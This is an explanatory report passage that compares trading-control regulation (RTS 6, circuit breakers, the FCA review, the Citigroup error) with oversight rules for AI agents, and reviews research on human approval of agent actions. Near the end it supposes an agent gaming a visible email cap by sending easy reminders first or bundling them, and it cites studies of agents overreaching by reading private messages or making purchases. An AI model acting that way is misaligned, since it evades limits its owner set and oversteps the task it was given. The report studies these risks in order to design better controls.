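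### What the UK regulator found at ten firms

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) is the most informative public source on whether firms follow these rules. The FCA, Britain's financial regulator, examined ten firms of different sizes that trade with their own money. Its staff read each firm's latest self-assessment, validation report and supporting documents to see whether the firm had covered every part of RTS 6 and what evidence it had for its conclusions. They then requested data and looked more closely at selected areas, partly in meetings with the firms.

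All ten firms had adequate pre-trade controls. Many ran the checks on their own servers, so an order that broke a limit never left the firm's systems. Firms introduced new algorithms slowly, starting with small pilot trades that staff monitored closely. Many fully reviewed long-established algorithms again before using them in another market. The FCA also found that the self-assessments were better than in its previous review, in 2018.

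Most of the weaknesses concerned people and paperwork. Some self-assessments skipped parts of the standard, such as outsourced IT and training for compliance staff. In some cases, nobody had written down who was responsible for the controls before and after each trade, or who was allowed to operate a particular algorithm. Some compliance teams did not understand the algorithms well enough to challenge the traders.

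Firms also varied in how they tested their algorithms. Some simulated a wide variety of crises and added new ones soon after they occurred, while others tried only a narrow range of market conditions. Firms that bought algorithms relied on the supplier's simulations, and some did not understand well how the supplier had developed the product. Nearly all companies that deploy AI agents are in this position, because they rent the model from somebody else.

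The FCA asked some firms for attestations, which are formal statements that a firm has met, or will meet, a requirement. In answer to a freedom of information request that September, the regulator said it had asked two firms. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) also confirms that it had sent firms no further data requests since the review.

All ten firms had adequate limits, which is encouraging because it shows that businesses of very different sizes can build and maintain them. But the review relied heavily on what the firms had written about themselves. The FCA does not describe testing the controls with deliberately faulty orders. It also does not explain how it chose the firms, and it mostly reports findings as "some", "many" or "most", so readers cannot calculate a failure rate.

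The published findings also have no section on kill functionality or live monitoring under RTS 6, the two requirements that depend most on a person acting in time. They do not report how quickly anyone responded to an alert. The nearest evidence comes instead from investigations of possible market abuse. In some cases a few people were responsible for a large volume of alerts, and firms without formal procedures often took longer to deal with them.

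A wider check had similar results. In 2024, ESMA and national regulators examined pre-trade controls across the EU, following up on a 2022 flash crash in the Nordic markets. According to ESMA's briefing, most firms had built the controls into their trading, but practices were "often divergent and not always robust". The Nordic crash came more than four years after RTS 6 took effect, so the standard did not eliminate flash crashes, but no one knows how many there would have been without it.

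ESMA now expects firms to count how often each control triggers and to use the counts when they revise their limits. These counts would help show whether the controls work, especially if firms separated real errors from legitimate orders, because the total number of blocked orders includes both.

### The EU AI Act's article on human oversight

The EU AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. Article 14, on human oversight, covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Most of these either have a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, education or law enforcement, or belong to products, such as medical devices, that already need safety approval under laws listed in Annex I.

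The European Commission's *Article 14*, with amendments up to July 2026, is mainly about design. Makers of high-risk systems must build them so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". Those people must be able to monitor the system, notice when something is wrong, and interpret, disregard or reverse its output. They also need a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts the system "in a safe state".

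Article 14 also requires that the people assigned to oversee a system be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what an automated system produces. For remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, unless EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate for police or border work.

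Unlike RTS 6, the article sets no deadline for alerts and does not require limits on what a system may do. It only requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context. Other parts of the Act fill some of the gaps. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to keep those logs for at least six months and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

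None of this applies yet. The main rules for high-risk systems were due to take effect in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days before the deadline. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to the products in Annex I. The legislators said they postponed the rules because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

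Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Makers of agents replace the underlying model every few months, so an older agent's exemption could depend on whether a new model counts as a significant change in design.

The amending law mentions "Agentic AI" only in a list of codes for the bodies that certify AI systems. The entry helps determine which bodies may assess which technologies, and imposes no duties specific to agents.

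Whether Article 14 covers an unattended agent therefore depends on what the agent does. An agent that screens job applicants overnight will probably be covered from December 2027. The agent that emails invoice reminders probably won't be, though general laws on data protection and contracts still apply to it. An agent that trades shares won't be covered either, because, according to ESMA, the Act does not currently class AI-based algorithmic trading as high-risk. Its owner must follow RTS 6 instead, and so already has stricter duties than the employer screening applicants will have.

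### Guidance from Singapore and the United States

Singapore was the first country to publish official guidance specifically for AI agents, on 22 January 2026. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* describes it as a "best-practice guide", so organisations are not legally required to follow it. The main risks the guidance covers are agents taking unauthorised or mistaken actions and people no longer checking them. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, the announcement by the responsible ministry (MDDI), links automation bias to systems that have "performed reliably in the past".

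The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which developed the framework, recommends requiring human approval only at significant checkpoints, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions. It also recommends that organisations regularly audit this human oversight. The audits are a precaution against failures by the approvers, and the FCA's findings on compliance staff suggest that the precaution is reasonable.

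Other recommendations resemble parts of the trading rules. Computer Weekly reports that organisations should define limits on an agent's autonomy and on its access to data and tools. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework* adds real-time monitoring and logs of the agent's planning and reasoning. It also describes how the framework would divide responsibility among an organisation's decision-makers, product teams and security teams, and use contracts to divide it with outside suppliers.

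American work on agents has so far consisted of standards projects and advice. In January 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the government standards agency NIST, asked the public for information on how to secure AI agents. The next month, it started an initiative on agent standards. NIST's standards are generally voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

In its annual oversight report of December 2025, FINRA warned that AI agents may, among other risks, act without human validation and approval, exceed the authority their user intended, or make chains of decisions that are hard to audit. It suggested that brokers consider where to keep a "human in the loop", how to track what agents do and how to restrict them. The report created no new obligations, but brokers' existing obligations apply regardless of the technology. If a customer's AI agent sends an order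 through a broker, the Market Access Rule applies to that order just as it would to one the customer typed.

### The rules side by side

The table compares the two trading rules with the AI Act and Singapore's framework.

| | Market Access Rule (US) | RTS 6 (EU and UK) | AI Act, high-risk systems (EU) | Agentic AI framework (Singapore) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding? | Yes | Yes | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | No |
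| Limits | Credit or capital thresholds; checks on price, size and duplicates | Price collars; maximum order value and size; message limits; cap on repeated executions | Article 14 requires none | Limits on autonomy and on access to data and tools |
| Monitoring | Surveillance staff receive trade reports immediately | Trader and independent risk staff monitor live; alerts within five seconds | People must be able to monitor the system and spot anomalies | Real-time monitoring; regular audits of human oversight |
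| Stopping | Software rejects orders over the limit | Firm can cancel any or all unexecuted orders at once | "Stop" button or similar, leading to a safe state | Agent waits for approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions |
| Records | Description of controls; yearly reviews and certificates | Software changes; every order for five years at high-frequency firms | Automatic logs for at least six months | Logs of planning and reasoning |
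| Named responsibility | Chief executive certifies every year | Designated person authorises each launch; firm can trace each order to an algorithm and a trader or client | Organisation using the system assigns competent people | Organisation divides duties among its teams and suppliers |

The trading rules are most specific about limits, where the AI Act is vaguest. One reason may be that the Act covers uses as different as exam marking and border control, which have no common unit to limit. People disagree about whether the trading controls suit AI agents at all. The AI Act and the Singapore framework cover the overseer's judgement more closely than the trading rules do. The Market Access Rule does not mention over-reliance, and RTS 6 addresses it only indirectly, through training and a second set of people who can challenge the trader.

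### Runs with nobody present

None of the binding rules in the table deals directly with an AI agent that runs while its owner is asleep. The Market Access Rule comes closest, because its main protection is software that refuses orders over the threshold, which works without anyone awake. People set the threshold beforehand, then read the reports and review the controls afterwards.

Applied to an AI agent that can act at any hour, RTS 6 would require two separate functions to each provide staff 168 hours a week, which together amounts to more than eight full-time jobs at 40 hours each. A trading firm can spread the cost by having the same staff monitor many algorithms, but a small business with a single invoice agent can't.

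Article 14 is harder to interpret. It requires that people *can* oversee a system while it is in use, which might mean only that the maker must supply good alerts and a working stop button. But people can hardly intervene in a run they first hear about the next morning, so a stricter reading would require someone whom an alert can reach in time. The proportionality clause could support either reading, depending on what is at stake, and no court can apply the article to a case before December 2027.

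An employer can sometimes avoid the problem by having a person review the agent's decisions before they take effect. For example, an agent could screen applicants overnight but hold its rejection letters until someone has looked at them in the morning, so that person could reverse any decision before it did harm. This delays the letters by a few hours and would probably satisfy both readings.

Singapore's checkpoints work in a similar way, because an agent that reaches one has to wait for an answer. Requests can then build up overnight, and a manager who arrives to find 40 of them from an agent that has not yet made a serious mistake may approve them all without reading them properly. Regular audits could detect this, for example by checking how long each approval took or by planting a request that the manager should refuse.

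The rules give little guidance on what an agent should do if it needs a person and nobody answers. The clearest model is the execution throttle in RTS 6, which keeps the system off until a designated person turns it back on. That suits the invoice agent, which can stop between two emails and resume the next day. But an agent stopped halfway through moving customer records between databases may leave some in both or in neither. Article 14 requires a stop to end in a safe state but does not define one, so the people who set up such an agent have to work out beforehand at which points it can safely stop.

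## Market data on trading halts

Stock exchanges halt and restart trading often enough for researchers to measure how prices behave before and after a halt. The data address two questions that also apply to agents with circuit breakers: how to restart after a halt, and whether a known threshold makes a halt more likely.

### How the American halts work

The United States has one circuit breaker for the whole stock market and another for individual shares. The market-wide one is based on how far the S&P 500 index has fallen since the previous day's close. According to NYSE's *MWCB FAQ*, a fall of 7% or 13% stops all trading for at least 15 minutes. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day. The 7% and 13% halts apply only between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m., and each can happen only once a day.

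In June 2010, the SEC introduced a rule that paused trading in an individual share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* describes the replacement it approved in May 2012, called limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside a price band. The band follows the share's average price over the previous five minutes and extends 5% each way for the shares of large companies and 10% for most others, with wider bands for very cheap shares. If trading gets stuck at the edge of the band, it pauses for five minutes. The band is therefore a pre-action check on every trade, and the pause is a circuit breaker for when that check isn't enough.

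The exchanges reached today's market-wide thresholds by trial and error. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by exchanges, FINRA and trading firms, gives the history. In 1988, the lower threshold was a fall of 250 points in the Dow Jones index, or about 12%. By early 1997 the exchanges had raised it to 350 points, but the Dow had grown so much that this was only about 5.4%. That October, a fall of 4.54% stopped trading for 30 minutes. When trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes and reached the higher threshold, which closed the market for the day. SEC staff noted that the Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945, and concluded that the thresholds were much too low. The exchanges switched to 10%, 20% and 30%. These were too high to halt trading during the 9% fall in the flash crash, and the exchanges then adopted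 the present figures.

A fixed cap on an agent can become outdated in the same way. If the invoice agent's owner doubles the number of customers, a cap of 200 emails will start to block ordinary work. A percentage cap adjusts automatically, but the agent must not be able to change the number the percentage is based on. Yesterday's closing price meets this condition, but the quota of the sell program in the flash crash did not, because the program's own sales helped to raise it.

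### More than a thousand halts in one morning

On 24 August 2015, American share prices fell sharply at the opening because of fears about the Chinese economy. WisdomTree's *ETFs* (2016) reports that both rising and falling prices triggered halts in individual securities that morning, more than 1,200 in all.

Most of the halts were in exchange-traded funds, which hold a collection of shares but trade like a single share. Markets Media's *August Volatility Draws SEC Scrutiny on ETFs* quotes an SEC commissioner who cited an estimate of over 1,000 fund halts, or about 85% of the total. The TRADE's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* attributes all 1,278 halts to 327 funds and similar products, but that total probably includes halts in ordinary shares. On either count, the affected funds averaged more than three halts each.

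In *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, Gerig and Murphy found that trading surged while offers to buy and sell were scarce. Funds that usually moved closely with the S&P 500 were especially likely to halt. A fund is worth about as much as the shares it holds, so it was hard to price while some of those shares had not yet started trading or had stopped.

NYSE Arca, an exchange that lists many funds, restricted how far a fund's price could move when it reopened after a halt. The limit was intended to prevent extreme prices, but SEC staff found that it slowed the recovery of funds that had fallen too far and may have caused further halts, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says*.

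### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 1 January 2016, after its CSI 300 share index fell 45% in three months the previous summer. A 5% move in either direction stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day.

*Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, describes two days of trading under the new circuit breaker. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m. and trading halted. Less than seven minutes after trading resumed, the loss reached 7% and the market closed for the day. On 7 January, the index fell 5% in 12 minutes and, after the halt, took about one more minute to reach 7%, which closed the market again. Regulators suspended the circuit breaker from 8 January.

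The thresholds were only two percentage points apart. After the first halt, anyone who still wanted to sell knew that another small fall would keep them from selling until the next day. The American thresholds of October 1997 were nearly as close together, and the MWCB Working Group reports that some people at the time thought the narrow gap may have added to the selling.

*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed price adjustment. The speed of the second fall on both days fits that conclusion, but it would also fit if investors had good reason to sell and the halt only made them wait.

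### Four halts in March 2020

The American market-wide circuit breaker did not trip again until the COVID-19 pandemic, when it stopped trading four times in ten days. Every halt came at the 7% threshold. The percentages below measure the index against the previous day's close.

| Date | Halt began | Lowest point after the halt | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.01% | −7.6% |
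| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.58% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.18% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.83% | −5.2% |

Prices fell further after all four halts, but they never reached 13%, so the market stayed open for the rest of each day.

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts appeared to calm the market "without causing harm". Its main evidence is that quoted prices moved less from second to second after trading resumed. In its conclusion, the group says this movement was about the same as in January 2020, before the crisis, but its detailed analysis supports that only for exchange-traded funds. Movement in other shares settled at the level typical of that turbulent spring. The group was also judging a system that its own members run and use. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the opening, when prices are usually most erratic, so some of the calming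 would probably have happened anyway.

A more independent study, *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?*, compared changes around the halts with changes in a comparison group. Immediately after trading resumed, prices became more volatile and the gap between buying and selling prices widened. But trading volume rose, and investors bought more of the shares that had fallen hardest. The study concludes that the halts helped on balance.

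Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, is less convinced. Chen told Vereckey, in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, that there were "no obvious signs of market dysfunction" as the index approached the threshold, and that the market would probably have been fine without the halts. The data can't settle this disagreement, because a market that works well after a halt might have worked just as well without one.

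### Why a threshold might attract prices

Suppose an investor has to sell $10 million of shares today and would normally spread the sales over the afternoon. If the index is down 6% and trading stops at 7%, a halt could prevent later sales, so the investor sells everything now. That pushes the index closer to the 7% limit and gives other investors a reason to hurry, a pattern economists call the magnet effect.

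Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out the theory in 1994 with a model of investors who need to trade for reasons unrelated to the share's value. They split their trades between two periods when there is no circuit breaker, but a circuit breaker leads them to trade earlier as the price nears the threshold, which makes prices more variable and a halt more likely. Sifat and Mohamad (2020), in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*, also describe a 1997 paper by Subrahmanyam in which well-informed traders withdraw their offers when they expect a halt. The 1997 paper suggests making halts partly random so that traders can't time their withdrawal.

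*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) models how debt can make prices more volatile as they approach the threshold for a trading halt. In the model, an optimistic investor borrows from a pessimistic one to buy extra shares. Nobody can sell during a halt, so the optimist must repay the debt before the halt begins. The pessimist will buy the shares only at a low price. The optimist foresees this and starts selling early, which increases volatility.

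In one worked example, news about the shares' underlying value produces daily volatility of 3%. Without a circuit breaker, trading raises this to at most about 3.2%. With a 5% breaker, volatility peaks at 6% if the threshold is reached early in the day and at 4.5% if it is reached later, because the market would be closed for less time. In a variant of the model, the breaker also has a benefit, making daily price ranges above 6% rarer, although ranges between 4.5% and 6% become more common.

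These figures assume that the halt lasts for the rest of the day, as China's 7% halt did, and that investors have no safe assets except loans to each other. A 15-minute pause should have a smaller effect. If investors have enough other safe assets, a wealthy optimist can own all the shares without borrowing, and the circuit breaker can then raise prices and reduce volatility.

### Evidence for and against the magnet effect

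Of the 33 empirical studies that Sifat and Mohamad list, 21 found a magnet effect and 12 did not. Twelve used only end-of-day prices, which can hardly reveal a rush that lasts a few minutes. The other 21 used prices from within the day, and 14 of those found the effect. Most of the studies concern price limits on individual shares, many of them in Asia, and the evidence is weaker for futures than for shares.

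China's circuit breaker gave researchers a rare chance to study a market-wide threshold. Jian and colleagues checked CSI 300 futures prices minute by minute for sudden jumps. They found jumps in 13 of 2,700 minutes (0.48%) during the ten trading days before the rule took effect, and in 10 of 624 minutes (1.60%) while it was in force. For each percentage point the index moved closer to the threshold, the chance of a jump in the next minute rose by about 1.2 percentage points. But the chance of a price fall in the next minute stayed near 50% even close to the threshold, and ordinary volatility did not rise significantly as the index neared it.

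A large fall can make prices jumpy even without a circuit breaker, so the researchers also examined a period before the rule in which the index had moved far enough to have triggered a halt. In that period, the distance to the would-be threshold had no significant effect on jumps. This is the right comparison, but the main result still depends on ten jumps. That result held for futures on one other Chinese index and was not statistically significant for a third. A 2016 study by Hao, also of China's market-wide breaker, found no magnet effect.

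American data raise the same problem. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) report in the published version of their paper that their empirical analysis supports the model. According to Vereckey, they used E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020 and found that, as the market neared a threshold, volatility rose faster and faster, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. But the S&P 500 fell 6% or more on only five days in that period, all between 9 and 18 March 2020, so the observations closest to the threshold come from a few days in one crisis.

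The MWCB Working Group draws the opposite conclusion from those days and sees no evidence of a magnet effect at either the 7% or the 13% threshold. On 11 March, the index fell 6.07% and then recovered, and on 16 March it stopped short of 13%. But the theory predicts only that a halt becomes more likely as prices get close to a threshold, so two near misses can't refute it.

Some studies have found that traders hold back near a threshold. Brogaard and Roshak, cited by Sifat and Mohamad, studied the 2,000 largest American shares before and after single-share halts began in 2010. Traders with good information seemed to avoid pushing prices close to the point at which trading would stop. This result differs from China's, perhaps because a five-minute pause in one share disrupts a trader much less than a market closed until the next day.

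On this evidence, a magnet effect seems most likely when the thresholds are close together and the next halt would be long. In the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*, the effect is smaller if the halt depends on how violently prices move rather than how far they have fallen. To weaken the effect, Chen similarly recommends that regulators look for direct signs of disorderly trading.

### How markets restart

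After a halt, American exchanges restart trading in each stock with an auction. They gather buy and sell orders, look for the price at which the most shares can trade, and then resume normal trading. In March 2020, every S&P 500 stock reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt.

Other exchanges wait for a share's main exchange to reopen it because they need the new price band, but *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found significant differences in when exchanges reopened. Exchanges also handled orders differently during the halt on 18 March. Three of Cboe's four share exchanges accepted orders throughout, while the fourth rejected new orders in the shares it listed until five minutes before the restart.

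Coordination with other markets was even looser. Staff at CME Group heard of each halt on a conference call and stopped futures trading by hand about one minute late, after about 4,400 contracts had traded. Options exchanges cancelled roughly 5,000 trades made after the halts began, while CME Group cancelled none. Before three of the halts, futures had also hit a 5% limit overnight while funds tracking the same index kept trading. *Market-wide circuit breakers*, by the trading firm Optiver, proposes coordinating the two markets before the opening as well, to keep the prices of related products from drifting apart.

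Since October 2020, futures have resumed five minutes before shares, so that share traders have a current futures price. Exchanges have also changed the limits on reopening prices that caused trouble in August 2015. Some now extend the auction if the price falls outside the permitted range. In March 2020, funds on exchanges with this feature were less likely to halt again within 30 minutes than funds on exchanges without it, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

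Rehearsals can expose faults in a restart plan before anyone needs it. While preparing a test in 2019, the main exchanges found that they had different plans for opening on the day after a 20% fall. They have since agreed on a common procedure.

Agents that depend on each other also need to restart in the right order. Suppose a fault pauses both the invoice agent and the program that records payments. If the agent resumes first, it will send reminders to customers who have already paid. If its circuit breaker counts emails, working through the backlog could also trigger another pause, much as rising prices triggered halts in August 2015. The owner could avoid this by having the agent discard the missed runs and start from a fresh list of unpaid invoices.

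### Applying the market data to agents

Nobody can observe the same trading day with and without a halt, but a simulation can run both versions. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) found that price limits and circuit breakers prevented falls in a simulated market about equally well when they used the same price range and time window. How well this result applies to real markets depends on how realistic the simulated traders' rules are.

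An agent's owner can make a better comparison by running a test copy on last month's invoices, with and without the circuit breaker, and counting the wrong emails sent and the correct ones delayed. The copy may behave differently each time, so each version needs several runs, and the test won't show how customers would have replied. It would still measure the harm from false alarms, which is very hard to measure in a market.

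Agent halts also differ from market halts because usually nobody rushes to act before an agent pauses. Customers who owe money, for example, don't hurry to receive a reminder before the invoice agent stops. The market evidence on the magnet effect therefore has little bearing on an agent that works alone and can't see its threshold.

That could change if the agent can see the limit. An agent told to finish a job that knows it will stop after 200 emails might send the easiest ones first, or combine several reminders into one email to stay under the cap. Market data can't show whether agents do this, but hiding the count and the threshold from the agent removes the opportunity. A shared limit is closer to the situation in Subrahmanyam's model. If ten agents draw on one daily budget of $500, each has a reason to spend early, before the others use it up. Giving each agent its own $50 would remove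 that reason, though some of the money might go unused.

A market halt gives thousands of people time to reconsider their orders, but a 15-minute pause at 2:00 a.m. doesn't help if the invoice agent's owner is asleep, because the agent will resume with the same fault. The agent should stay paused, like a program stopped by an execution throttle under RTS 6, until a person restarts it or an automatic test shows that the cause is gone.

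## Studies of people who monitor and approve automated actions

Keeping a paused agent off until a person restarts it helps only if that person notices the pause and judges the fault correctly. Watching every run or approving every action is even more demanding. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the Second World War, and in 2026 researchers and AI companies published data on how people answer approval requests from agents.

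### Waiting for something to go wrong

During World War II, British airmen on long flights over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and motivated, but the longer they watched, the more blips they missed. The Royal Air Force asked for help, and psychologist Norman Mackworth built a laboratory version of the job called the clock test. A pointer moved around a blank dial in regular steps, and participants had to report the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter published by the US National Academies, accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more slowly over the rest of the two-hour session.

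Later experiments found that people catch more signals when signals are common, and fewer when harmless events come quickly. In many of these experiments, people could still tell signals from harmless events at the end of the session but had become less willing to report a signal, perhaps because they had learned how rare signals were. An agent that takes many actions and makes few mistakes is therefore hard for a person to monitor well.

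In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) argued that factory designers who see the operator as unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the rest. The operator's job is then mostly to watch for rare faults and take over when one occurs. People are bad at this kind of watching, and their skill at taking over fades without practice. They also need to know what the plant is doing when they take over. Operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for that.

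Bainbridge called it "impossible" to keep effective watch on a quiet display for more than about half an hour. Mackworth's results don't support so strong a claim, since a 10% drop still leaves people catching most of what they caught at the start. But Bainbridge's remedy, an automatic alarm for rare faults, makes sense even if people get only somewhat worse at keeping watch.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments in which people checked automated systems too little when other tasks competed for their attention. Both experts and novices did this, and simple practice did not correct it. Most people who own an AI agent also have competing tasks, because they got the agent so they could do something else.

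Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They recommend rotating overseers and adding deliberate friction at important decisions. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence concerns people who use AI to write or code, so it supports the worry about fading skills better than it supports any particular remedy.

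### The Citigroup order of May 2022

On 2 May 2022, a bank holiday in Britain, a trader at Citigroup's London brokerage meant to sell $58 million of European shares but typed 58 million into the box for the number of index units instead of the dollar value. This created orders worth $444 billion in 349 different shares. Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks, later published detailed accounts in the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) and the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024).

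The trader did check the size of the order, using a field that multiplied the number of units by the index's last price. But the price feed was down, so the software used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked right. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

At 8:56 a.m., a pop-up listed 711 alerts, of which 65 were hard blocks and 646 were warnings. Only 18 were visible without scrolling, and the trader clicked "Override soft warnings" without scrolling down. A final box showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended sale, and the trader clicked "OK".

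| Control | Type | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the value and size of each order | Hard block | Stopped 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| 646 other alerts in the pop-up | Warning | Trader overrode them with one click |
| Final confirmation box | Warning | Trader clicked "OK" |
| Checks for missing data and closed markets | Hard block | Stopped seven orders worth $7 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during trading | Circuit breaker | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
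| Live monitoring by two teams | People | Neither team alerted the trader |
| Trader's look at the desk's overall position | Reconciliation check | Trader cancelled the whole order |

The trader cancelled the order at 9:10:30, nearly 14 minutes after the trading program had started. By then it had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million, and two regulators fined it about £62 million in total.

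The hard blocks stopped more than half of the mistaken order by value, while the warnings stopped none of it. This is only one event, and the warnings were badly designed. One was supposed to show the order's total value but instead showed a message that the value could not be found. The blocks applied only to individual orders within the larger one that exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares, so the rest got through. A limit on the order as a whole would have stopped everything, and Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013.

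The monitoring failed for more ordinary reasons. The team that usually watched these trades was on leave and had handed over to another desk at 8:48, eight minutes before the pop-up. That desk received 284 alerts about large orders but did not pass them on; its staff were busy calling colleagues and reading the news to find out why the market was falling. A second team's software hid 226 of 234 suspension alerts. That team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, after the trader had cancelled, and waited four hours before following up.

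The trader eventually caught the mistake at 9:07, after opening a risk report expecting a position of about plus $1.1 billion and seeing minus $800 million, and growing. Noticing that one number is wrong when you know what it should be is much easier than finding the alert that matters among hundreds. Cancelling still took several attempts and about three and a half minutes.

### How people answer agents' requests

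Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gave the figure as 93%. These rates don't by themselves show carelessness, because a perfectly careful user would approve 99% of requests if only one in 100 deserved a refusal.

Anthropic tested whether people catch dangerous commands when asked to approve them. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier, the model that judges actions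 in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands.

The testers caught six commands that the classifier missed. Requiring both to approve would have raised the number caught from 937 to 943, a very small gain for interrupting more than a thousand sessions. But the testers weren't working on their own projects, and people may read more carefully when their own data is at risk. Anthropic also published the result to explain why it was making the classifier the default. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and it conceded in its earlier post that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for people who already check every action carefully.

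People did much better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who had to approve or block every action blocked about 60% of the ones that overreached.

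The gap is probably due in part to how often bad requests appeared. They made up seven of the 18 requests in Yan's study, but Anthropic's testers saw only one per session, and the clock-test research suggests that people miss more when signals are rare. Anthropic's setup is closer to normal conditions, because people would soon stop using an agent that overstepped on 39% of its actions. Yan's participants may also have done better because the descriptions were in plain language and the study took only about 11 minutes. Yan's figure may also understate people's judgement, because most participants let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which was outside the task but hardly harmful.

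Many people stop answering prompts altogether. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code approve everything automatically about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That seems plausible for someone at the keyboard, but someone who stops approving an unattended agent's steps isn't there to interrupt it instead.

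Developers' own accounts of their oversight are more favorable than the experiment's results. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time.

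Reading a request carefully doesn't help if it leaves out important information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. User review played a part in 105 of them, including 80 in which users had turned on automatic approval and 31 in which the prompt was uninformative. In one of the 31, the agent asked to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but could contain anything. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information needed to judge an action may lie outside the action. If the invoice agent asks to email a customer about a $400 bill, the request looks fine unless the owner knows that the customer paid yesterday.

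### When the request arrives at night

An unattended agent's request for approval may wait for hours, so someone has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers. The agent can treat silence as a refusal, keep waiting, or go ahead. The experiments above tested people who were present to answer, so the choice has to be based on the downsides of each option.

If an agent goes ahead when nobody answers its approval request, the request is only a notice. That can be reasonable when delay would do more harm than a mistake and the action is easy to undo. For example, a security agent might disconnect a laptop that seems infected if nobody objects within five minutes. But if the action is irreversible, the agent would be treating an owner who is asleep as having agreed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that the major agent platforms are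 converging on a stricter rule, in which an agent pauses before a consequential action and resumes only on an "explicit, recorded decision".

Waiting follows that rule, but the facts can change in the meantime. The invoice agent might ask at 2:00 a.m. to send a reminder. If the customer pays at 7:00 and the owner approves the request at 9:00, the reminder goes out after the customer has paid. The agent should check the balance again just before sending, and the approval should lapse if anything in the request has changed.

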